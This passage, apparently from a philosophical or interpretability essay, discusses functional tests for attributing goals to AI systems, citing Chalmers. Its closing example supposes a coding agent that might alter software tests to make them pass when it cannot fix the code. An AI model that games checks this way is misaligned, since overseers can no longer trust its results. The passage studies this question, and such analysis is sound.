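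These tests concern what the states represent and how the system uses them, so a researcher can carry them out without the words "belief" and "goal". For Chalmers, a state counts as a goal in the generalized sense if the system uses it the way the dial is used. But a single test may not justify the predictions people make when they hear the word "goal". Suppose a coding agent has a state that represents all the software tests passing, and this state affects which commands it runs. To predict whether the agent will alter those tests when it can't repair the code, we still have to find out whether the state guides it towards making the tests pass by any means, or only towards code that works.
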